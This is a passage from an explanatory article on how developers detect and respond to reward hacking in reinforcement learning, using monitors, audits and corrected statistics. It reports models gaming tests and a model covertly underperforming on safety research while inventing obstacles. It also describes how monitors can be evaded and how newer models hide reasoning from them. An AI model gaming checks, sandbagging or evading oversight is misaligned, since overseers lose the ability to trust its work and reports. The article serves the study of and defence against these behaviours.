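| Internal activations | A numerical pattern that earlier hacks produced | A new kind of hack may produce a different pattern |

A language model can read the first three, separately or together. Activations are the intermediate numbers the policy computes as it processes text, so monitoring them requires access to the policy's internals and usually a specially trained classifier.

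OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it plans to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reports a test of monitors on a real training run. The policy, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, had to add features to code so that all the unit tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model, prompted to look for signs of hacking or skipped tests.

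During the run, the policy found two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment. One used a bug to exit early, before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception that made the testing software skip tests. Once the researchers knew about these hacks, they found them with a simple text search and used the results to measure how many the monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Average | Flags that matched either hack |
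|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, final output and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Monitors that also read the chain of thought caught many more hacks, with only slightly lower precision (the share of flags that are correct). The precision figures are rough and probably too low, because flags on real hacks other than the ones being measured counted as mistakes.

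The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and both caught the early exits at about the same time. Hacks that common are easy for people to find without a monitor. The monitor was more useful for hacks that worked on only a few problems, which appeared as small spikes in the plot of flags. For example, the policy decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, and it copied whole software libraries to replace their checking functions. Because these hacks were found during the run, the developers could repair the environments.

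The 95% figure covers only two hacks, both easy to find by text search. Hacks that neither the monitor nor the researchers noticed could not count as misses, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that there may be many. They also found that rewarding a model for passing a monitor can make its reasoning less informative.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking reasoning.

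Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports OpenAI's tests of whether models can change their reasoning on request. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. In separate tests, some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning, so a monitor could have examined only the tool calls.

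These results don't give a detection rate for reward hacking. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and a policy that exploits a grader during training usually has no such instruction. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, but this is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model is also harder to monitor.

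Monitors have also missed problems when nobody asked the model to hide them. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes a November OpenAI report that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour. The researchers measured it by giving Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities research. This shows that changing a task's description can reveal a problem that a monitor misses, although the behaviour isn't reward hacking and the researchers had no evidence that it was strategic.

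Monitorability may continue to decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of it: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they do write. Better text prediction and some changes in model design improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In a summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

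Astra uses looped Transformers, which run some layers several times and so allow more computation between written tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

### How well current monitors detect hacks

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) compared six inexpensive language models as monitors, with no extra training for the job. It combined examples from six public datasets into 5,021 pairs of a task and a response, and just over half of the responses were hacks. Each monitor gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the response was a hack, and a score of 50 or more counted as a flag.

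The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response, with ties counting as half. If three hacks score 90, 80 and 40, and two honest responses score 60 and 10, the hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

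AUROC measures only ranking. If a monitor added 45 points to every score in this example, the AUROC would stay the same, but both honest responses would be above the threshold of 50.

| Monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy on multi-turn tool use | Accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
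| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | Incomplete | Not compared |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that the monitor flags. The AUROC figures pool all the datasets, so they include comparisons between an obvious hack from one dataset and an obviously honest response from another. Calculating the AUROC separately for each dataset and averaging the results lowers Qwen 3.5 Flash's figure from 0.962 to 0.943.

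The two datasets with multi-turn tool use are MALT, from the evaluation organisation METR, and a dataset from the company Patronus called TRACE, which is unrelated to the TRACE score. On these, the four strongest models with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets. The share of hacks they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points, so most of the extra errors were missed hacks. The tool-use examples also differed from the rest in length, format and type of hack, so the results don't show which difference caused the drop. But coding agents in training produce rollouts much more like the tool-use examples than like short answers.

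The benchmark may also be easier than a real run because about 85% of its units come from datasets whose creators deliberately prompted models to hack. A policy that discovers a loophole through training may exploit it less obviously.

The chain of thought also helped less here than in the 2025 experiment. On a set of 800 examples, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 and left GPT-5 Nano's at 0.816. On a larger set, removing it raised the AUROC of the small model Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849. Many of the examples probably had little or no separate reasoning to remove, so these results don't directly test the earlier finding. But they suggest that developers should test a monitor with and without the reasoning before choosing what to give it.

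Training a monitor on known hacks may not help with unfamiliar ones. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B as a monitor on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Its AUROC rose in five cases but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 in the other. Training also made the monitor much more confident in some of its wrong answers.

### Monitoring internal activations

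A monitor that reads activations doesn't rely on the text the policy writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, March 2026) tested such a monitor on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of tasks with exploitable scoring rules, paired with responses that exploit them.

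The researchers recorded the activations in the last four layers of each copy. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that convert activations into a set of features with only a few active at a time. They then trained simple classifiers on these features to tell the two copies apart. For each token in a new response, the classifiers estimated the probability that the activations came from the hacking copy. The monitor averaged these estimates over tokens and layers and flagged the response if the average was at least 0.5.

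They then tried the monitor on new copies whose fine-tuning data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples, and compared its results with GPT-4o's judgements of the written answers. F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across these mixed copies and the fully hacking ones.

In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that read only the first part of the reasoning would therefore work better on some models than on others.

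This is weaker evidence than the F1 scores suggest. The classifiers learned to distinguish two copies of a model, so they may partly detect the effects of fine-tuning instead of hacking in a particular response. The labels came from another language model, and all the hacking examples came from one dataset. Because the researchers supplied those examples, the experiment doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a hack that a policy discovers during a long run. In the earlier arithmetic experiment with a planted grader bug, classifiers that read activations added little to simple text matching.

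OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the larger system in which the company now uses activation monitors. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that these monitors screen much of the company's traffic first and are set to accept some false alarms in order to catch more problems. For the most advanced reinforcement learning runs, OpenAI skips this stage and has a language model read the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

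### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose a run produces 10,000 rollouts, of which 1% are hacks, and the monitor catches 90% of the hacks and flags 3.5% of honest rollouts, the false-positive rate of Qwen 3.5 Flash in RH-Detect. The monitor would flag 90 hacks and about 347 honest rollouts, so about 79% of its flags would be false alarms.

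Of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are hacks, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 3.5% of the 9,900 honest rollouts, or about 347. So only 90 of its roughly 437 flags, about 21%, are real hacks.

| Share of rollouts that are hacks | Total flags | Real hacks among them | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 350 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 437 | 90 | 21% |
| 5% | 783 | 450 | 58% |
| 20% | 2,080 | 1,800 | 87% |

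This problem does not show up on a benchmark in which half the examples are hacks, because about 96% of the flags there would be correct at the same error rates.

A second check can remove many false alarms. In OpenAI's system, an investigative agent examines the cases that the language model flags, and it can run code to check the evidence. Suppose a second monitor examined the 437 flagged rollouts, with the same error rates as the first but independent mistakes. It would keep 81 of the real hacks and about 12 of the false alarms, so 87% of the remaining flags would be real. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because different language models often wrongly flag the same honest rollouts. The second check also can't recover the 10 hacks that the first monitor missed.

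### Correcting the flag rate

To compare hacking with reward, developers need an estimate of how many rollouts are hacks, which they can calculate without knowing which flags are correct. Let f be the share of rollouts that the monitor flags, d the share of hacks it catches, e its false-positive rate and h the true share of hacks. Then

f = d × h + e × (1 − h)

Rearranging gives

h = (f − e) / (d − e)

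In the example, f is 4.37%, so the estimate is (0.0437 − 0.035) / (0.90 − 0.035), or about 1%.

When hacks are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the estimated share of hacks. If the researchers measured that rate by running the monitor on 1,000 honest rollouts and got 35 flags, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 2.5% to 4.8%. With a flag rate of 4.37%, the share of hacks could be anywhere from zero to about 2%.

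Changes in the flag rate are easier to interpret if the monitor's error rates stay constant, because most of the false alarms cancel out. If the flag rate then rises by 10 percentage points, the share of hacks has risen by 0.10 / 0.865, or about 12 points. Suppose the grader gives only pass or fail, every hack passes, and the grader's acceptance rate has risen by 30 points over the same period. The additional hacks would account for about 12 of those 30 points.

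### Measuring the errors again as the policy changes

A monitor's error rates can change even if the monitor doesn't. In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in an environment where it could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. They used GPT-4o to monitor only the chain of thought. The share of hacks GPT-4o caught rose to nearly 100% during training because the model became more open about cheating. In such a run, the flag rate would exaggerate the growth in hacking, since the monitor missed more of the early hacks.

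The monitor's error rates can also change in ways that hide growth in reward hacking. The table shows three hypothetical checkpoints from different runs. The last column gives the estimate developers would get if they still assumed a 90% detection rate and a 3.5% false-positive rate.

| Checkpoint | True share of hacks | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flag rate | Estimated share of hacks |
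|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original error rates | 5% | 90% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 5% |
| Hacks are harder to detect | 10% | 40% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 4% |
| Honest work looks more suspicious | 1% | 90% | 7% | 7.8% | 5% |

Hacking is twice as common in the second case as in the first, but the flag rate is lower. This could happen if the policy stopped mentioning the loophole in its reasoning. In the third case, the policy might have learned to install missing software before running tests, which is legitimate but can look like interference with the environment.

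A change in the training tasks can have the same effect, because a monitor may work better on some tasks than others. OpenAI warns that such changes complicate comparisons between models. Developers can avoid this problem by running the same version of the monitor on outputs from a fixed set of prompts, but they still need to check for changes in the policy's behaviour.

They can do this by auditing random samples of both flagged and unflagged rollouts at several checkpoints. The two samples also give a direct estimate of hacking:

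share of hacks = flag rate × share of flagged rollouts that are hacks + (1 − flag rate) × share of unflagged rollouts that are hacks

The unflagged rollouts take the most work to check. In the example with 10,000 rollouts, only 10 of the 9,563 unflagged ones are hacks. Someone who reads 300 of them will probably find none, which gives an upper limit of about 1% on the hack rate among unflagged rollouts. Adding the hacks found among the flagged rollouts gives an estimated overall hack rate between 0.9% and 1.9%, before allowing for sampling error in the flagged group.

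Where OpenAI uses activation monitors for initial screening, it sends a random 5% of the unflagged traffic to a language-model reviewer, because it is still assessing whether the monitors can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Automated review covers far more rollouts than people could read, but it finds only what the reviewer can detect, so people still need to audit some of the rollouts that both monitors passed.

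## Reaching a verdict on a run

Each check has weaknesses that the others can partly make up for, so it's best to combine them. In a hypothetical run, developers train a policy on programming tasks for 400 steps, grading it with the tests supplied for each task. Training reward rises from 0.45 to 0.75, and they compare an early checkpoint with the last one.

| Check | Step 50 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
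| Acceptance on fixed prompts, with the same tests | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Hacks found in a random sample of accepted outputs | 4 of 100 | 45 of 150 |
| Hacks as a share of all outputs, estimated from a monitor | 2% | 20% |
| Acceptance when the prompt doesn't show any tests | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Acceptance on the fixed prompts rose by 26 points, so changes in the prompts or overfitting can explain only about four of the 30 points in the training curve. The auditors judged all the other accepted outputs correct, so correctness is acceptance multiplied by the share of accepted outputs that are not hacks:

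step 50: 0.42 × 0.96 = 0.40

step 400: 0.68 × 0.70 = 0.48

If we treat acceptance as exact, the approximate 95% ranges are 0.38–0.42 and 0.43–0.53. The run therefore contains both learning and hacking. Of the 26-point increase, about 7 points come from additional correct outputs and 19 from additional hacks.

The other two checks agree with the audits. After correction for its error rates, the monitor gives about the same share of hacks as the audits do. Hiding the tests hardly affects the early policy's acceptance but lowers the late policy's to 0.50, as we'd expect if the late policy had learned to memorise the visible answers.

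The conclusion that the policy improved depends on how well the auditors recognise hacks. If they caught fewer than about 72% of the hacks at both checkpoints, correctness fell.

Comparing only two checkpoints can also hide a recent decline. Suppose acceptance was 0.55 at step 200 and the auditors found 12 hacks in 150 accepted outputs. Correctness at step 200 would be about 0.51, slightly higher than at step 400. The ranges overlap, so this doesn't prove a decline, but acceptance has risen by 13 points since step 200 with no sign that correctness has improved.

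### Choosing what to do next

| Choice | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Audits find few hacks, and their share isn't growing | Training reinforces any hacks that the checks missed |
| Sample more | The decision depends on an uncertain estimate | Careful reading takes time |
| Stop | Hacks are spreading, and nobody has a repair ready | The policy keeps what it has already learned |
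| Return to a checkpoint before onset | An earlier policy has most of the improvement and few of the hacks | The policy can find the same loophole again |
| Repair the grader and rerun | The developers know what the loophole is and can close it | A new run is expensive, and the repair may reject correct outputs |

Reading more outputs is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. In the invented run, the hacked share at step 400 is between about 23% and 38%, so reading more would not change the conclusion that the policy is hacking. If the auditors had found 9 hacks in 150 outputs, the difference from 4 in 100 could easily be chance, and they should read more.

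These developers have good reason to stop the run, repair the tests and restart from step 200. They can check the repair by running the new tests on the outputs they have already audited. The tests should reject the 45 hacks and accept the 105 correct programs.

Going back to step 200 without repairing the tests would probably only delay the hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B ten times on hard programming problems with a loophole in the tests. Each run had the problems in a different order, and without a monitor all ten ended in hacking.

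Sometimes developers can repair the reward and keep training. When Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, Jackson and colleagues stopped discarding those calls and counted them as negative examples. Their process can produce a new checkpoint about every five hours, and they test each one for regressions before release. They can therefore try a repair quickly, and with less risk than partway through a months-long run.

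### False alarms and further reinforcement

Suppose h is the probability that a run is hacking, F is the cost of stopping a healthy run, and D is the cost of continuing a run that is hacking. Stopping is the better choice when

h × D > (1 − h) × F

If the loss from continuing a run with reward hacking is ten times the loss from a false alarm, developers should stop once the probability of hacking exceeds about 9%. A false alarm wastes staff time, leaves hardware idle and delays the run, but developers can resume from the latest checkpoint if the audit finds nothing. Continuing while the model is hacking wastes at least the computation used for steps they will later discard.

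Reward hacking may also damage the model in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments that were vulnerable to hacking (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025, as summarised in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026). The models that learned to hack also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broadly harmful behaviour "emergent misalignment".

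The study shows that continuing to train can do harm well beyond bad code, but not how often an ordinary run would have this effect, because the models had received information about the hacks in advance.

Jose and Stastny found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and included hints about possible hacks in the prompt. They measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail and one where it could frame a colleague. Misalignment rose as hacking spread, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

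They also tried to prevent the effect by first training the model on invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Instead, the model learned to hack sooner and became more misaligned. Its misalignment levelled off once nearly every rollout was a hack, which Jose and Stastny attribute to GRPO having no differences in reward left to learn from. If they are right, stopping training while a hack is still spreading prevents much more harm than stopping after nearly every rollout uses it.

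Telling the model in its training prompt that hacking was acceptable worked better. The model still hacked, but its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. However, Jose and Stastny report that another team found no measurable benefit from this method on the models it tested.

The models that hacked in these experiments ended up doing so in almost every rollout, so it is unclear how much wider harm to expect in a run like the invented one, where hacks make up 20% of outputs. Still, losing a day to audit a run is a small loss compared with the possible damage, so developers should be willing to accept quite a few false alarms.

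### Penalising or discarding flagged rollouts

Developers who can't close a loophole can use a monitor to flag rollouts that exploit it. They can then subtract a penalty from each flagged rollout's reward or exclude the rollout from the update.

The earlier Qwen3-4B experiments compared these responses. The model in those experiments learned to overwrite its test function within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps without intervention, 79% of its answers to held-out problems were hacks. The researchers ran each combination below three times.

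| Monitor | Penalty | Discarding |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | About 0% of answers were hacks | 0.9% of answers were hacks |
| Activation monitor | 0% of answers were hacks | One run ended in hacking |
| Language-model judge | Some protection, but less learning | Two runs ended in hacking |

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop paper, concludes that the best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

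A penalty has to be large enough to make hacking unprofitable. In the programming task, a program that passed earned 3.5, including 0.5 for its format, and a wrong program in the right format earned 0.5. Suppose a flagged hack also gets 0.5 and the monitor catches 90% of hacks:

average reward for hacking = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Hacking then earns more reward than giving a wrong answer. A penalty that lowers the reward for a flagged hack to −0.5 brings the average reward for hacking down to −0.1. But a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer.

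Discarding flagged rollouts can fail when the monitor flags most of a batch, because the few hacks it misses then make up a larger share of the remaining rollouts. It also removes the negative reward that could teach the policy to stop hacking, the same weakness Composer exploited. Even when the researchers used true labels to discard every hack, the model increasingly wrote correct programs that also overwrote the tests.

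Wong and colleagues' follow-up was less encouraging. It used ten runs per setting, mostly of 400 steps each. With simple penalties, most runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor read activations or was a language-model judge. The policies learned to evade the monitors, and a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

The training data for the activation monitor may explain part of the difference. In the earlier experiments, the researchers trained it on examples of the same loophole, while the follow-up's standard version used examples from other tasks. Wong and colleagues also trained a monitor on outputs from three runs that had ended in hacking, then repeated those runs with the same data order, and none of the repeats ended in hacking. A failed run can therefore help make a repeat of it safer, but repeating whole runs is too expensive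 for most large training projects.

Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking, but very strong ones could leave the policy giving only incorrect answers. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correctness.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, because a policy that can earn reward by solving the problems has less to gain from a loophole. When the untrained model could solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

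Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements in two other settings. In the first, a medical chatbot earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Using a stronger judge, flagging more answers and including easier questions cut the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, with no loss of performance. The hacking rate fell to the same level as in training without the loophole, which was still above zero.

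In the second setting, the policy wrote biographies and could earn more reward by inventing facts. A similar combination with a stronger judge cut the hacking rate by 86.2 points, but the best version with an activation monitor cut it by only 9 points. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking in any setting without affecting performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training environment. For the invented run, where the developers know which tests are weak, repairing those tests is better than penalising flagged rollouts.

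### Using audits to correct training

Audits can also help correct training while the grader's faults remain. Moya and colleagues propose auditing a random sample of the outputs the grader accepts and using the results to push the policy away from errors the grader accepted.

Let g be the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises acceptance fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. The corrected update is

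update = g − λ [ h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g ]

λ sets the strength of the correction. The subtracted term in the brackets removes any overlap between h and g, so for very small steps the correction doesn't change how fast acceptance grows. If the grader accepts every correct output, any reduction in errors from the correction must then increase correct outputs by the same amount.

The developers can estimate h by auditing a random sample of accepted outputs. If they audit a quarter of them, they can count each error four times, which makes the estimate right on average.

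Moya and colleagues tested this on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had raised acceptance while correctness collapsed. All the runs in the table started from the same model and lasted 20 rounds.

| Training | Average audits per run | Correct outputs | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Correction, auditing every accepted output | 292.6 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
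| Correction, auditing a quarter of them | 72.0 | 95.2% | 4.4% |

A simpler correction that subtracts h without removing the overlap did about as well in the end, reaching 96.1% correctness when a quarter of accepted outputs were audited. The full version improved sooner. With every accepted output audited, it reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

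These results show that a small amount of outside information can reverse a run that would otherwise go badly wrong. But the model had only half a billion parameters, the task was a toy one, and a program supplied perfect audit labels. Each run had only 320 outputs, so 72 audits covered more than a fifth of them. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs in a batch of 25,000 could mean reading thousands of outputs at every step. A much lower audit rate would make each step's correction noisy, because each error found would have to represent many undetected ones.

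Another approach uses audits to estimate the grader's average error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) audits both accepted and rejected outputs, then adjusts training for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 18.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 16.4% when the researchers used the grader's verdicts directly. On MATH-500, the score rose only from 70.8% to 71.7%. Average error rates don't identify which outputs are wrong, so this method suits random errors better than a loophole that the policy can exploit repeatedly.

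### How the counting rule changes the result

Even when everyone agrees on which outputs are hacks, the measured improvement depends on whether developers count them as successes, count them as failures, or leave them out.

| Rule for hacks | Success rate at step 50 | Success rate at step 400 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 42.0% | 68.0% | 26.0 points |
| Count as failures | 40.3% | 47.6% | 7.3 points |
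| Leave out | 41.0% | 59.8% | 18.8 points |

Counting hacks as failures gives the share of all attempts in which the policy solved the task. Leaving them out estimates how well the policy could do without hacking, but only if it would have solved those tasks as often as the others. If the policy mostly hacks when a task is too hard, the 59.8% estimate is too high.

The choice can matter even more in practice. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's finished GPT-5.6 Sol model, so its results are not from a training run. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

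| Rule for cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures. Excluding them instead removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the range became so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Reporting only one of them, without the rule used to calculate it, would be badly misleading.

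### What a report should disclose

A report that claims genuine improvement should give readers enough information to redo the calculation. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on generating new versions of mathematics problems, is a good model for reporting an audit. Experts checked 220 items, 209 of them newly generated problems, and found no errors. For the new problems, this gives a 95% upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But problems in the same family share a program that computes the answer, so one fault could affect several of them. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0%, and the paper gives both figures.

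For a training run, the report should disclose:

- Acceptance on fixed prompts at several checkpoints, with the grader's version, the sampling settings and any changes made during the run.
- How the auditors chose outputs, how many they read at each checkpoint, and how many were correct, hacks, honest mistakes or unclear. If several outputs came from the same prompt, the range should allow for that.
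- How well the auditors recognise known hacks. In the invented run, this determines whether the policy improved at all.
- The rule for counting hacks, and the result under the other rules.
- Any penalties, discarded rollouts or corrections based on audits. If a monitor influenced training, the evidence of improvement should come from a different check.
- Every run the developers tried, including those they stopped or restarted, since the same settings can lead to hacking in one run and not in another.
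- Who carried out the audit, and who could block its publication. METR, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve its post, and said that it did not change its conclusions as a result.
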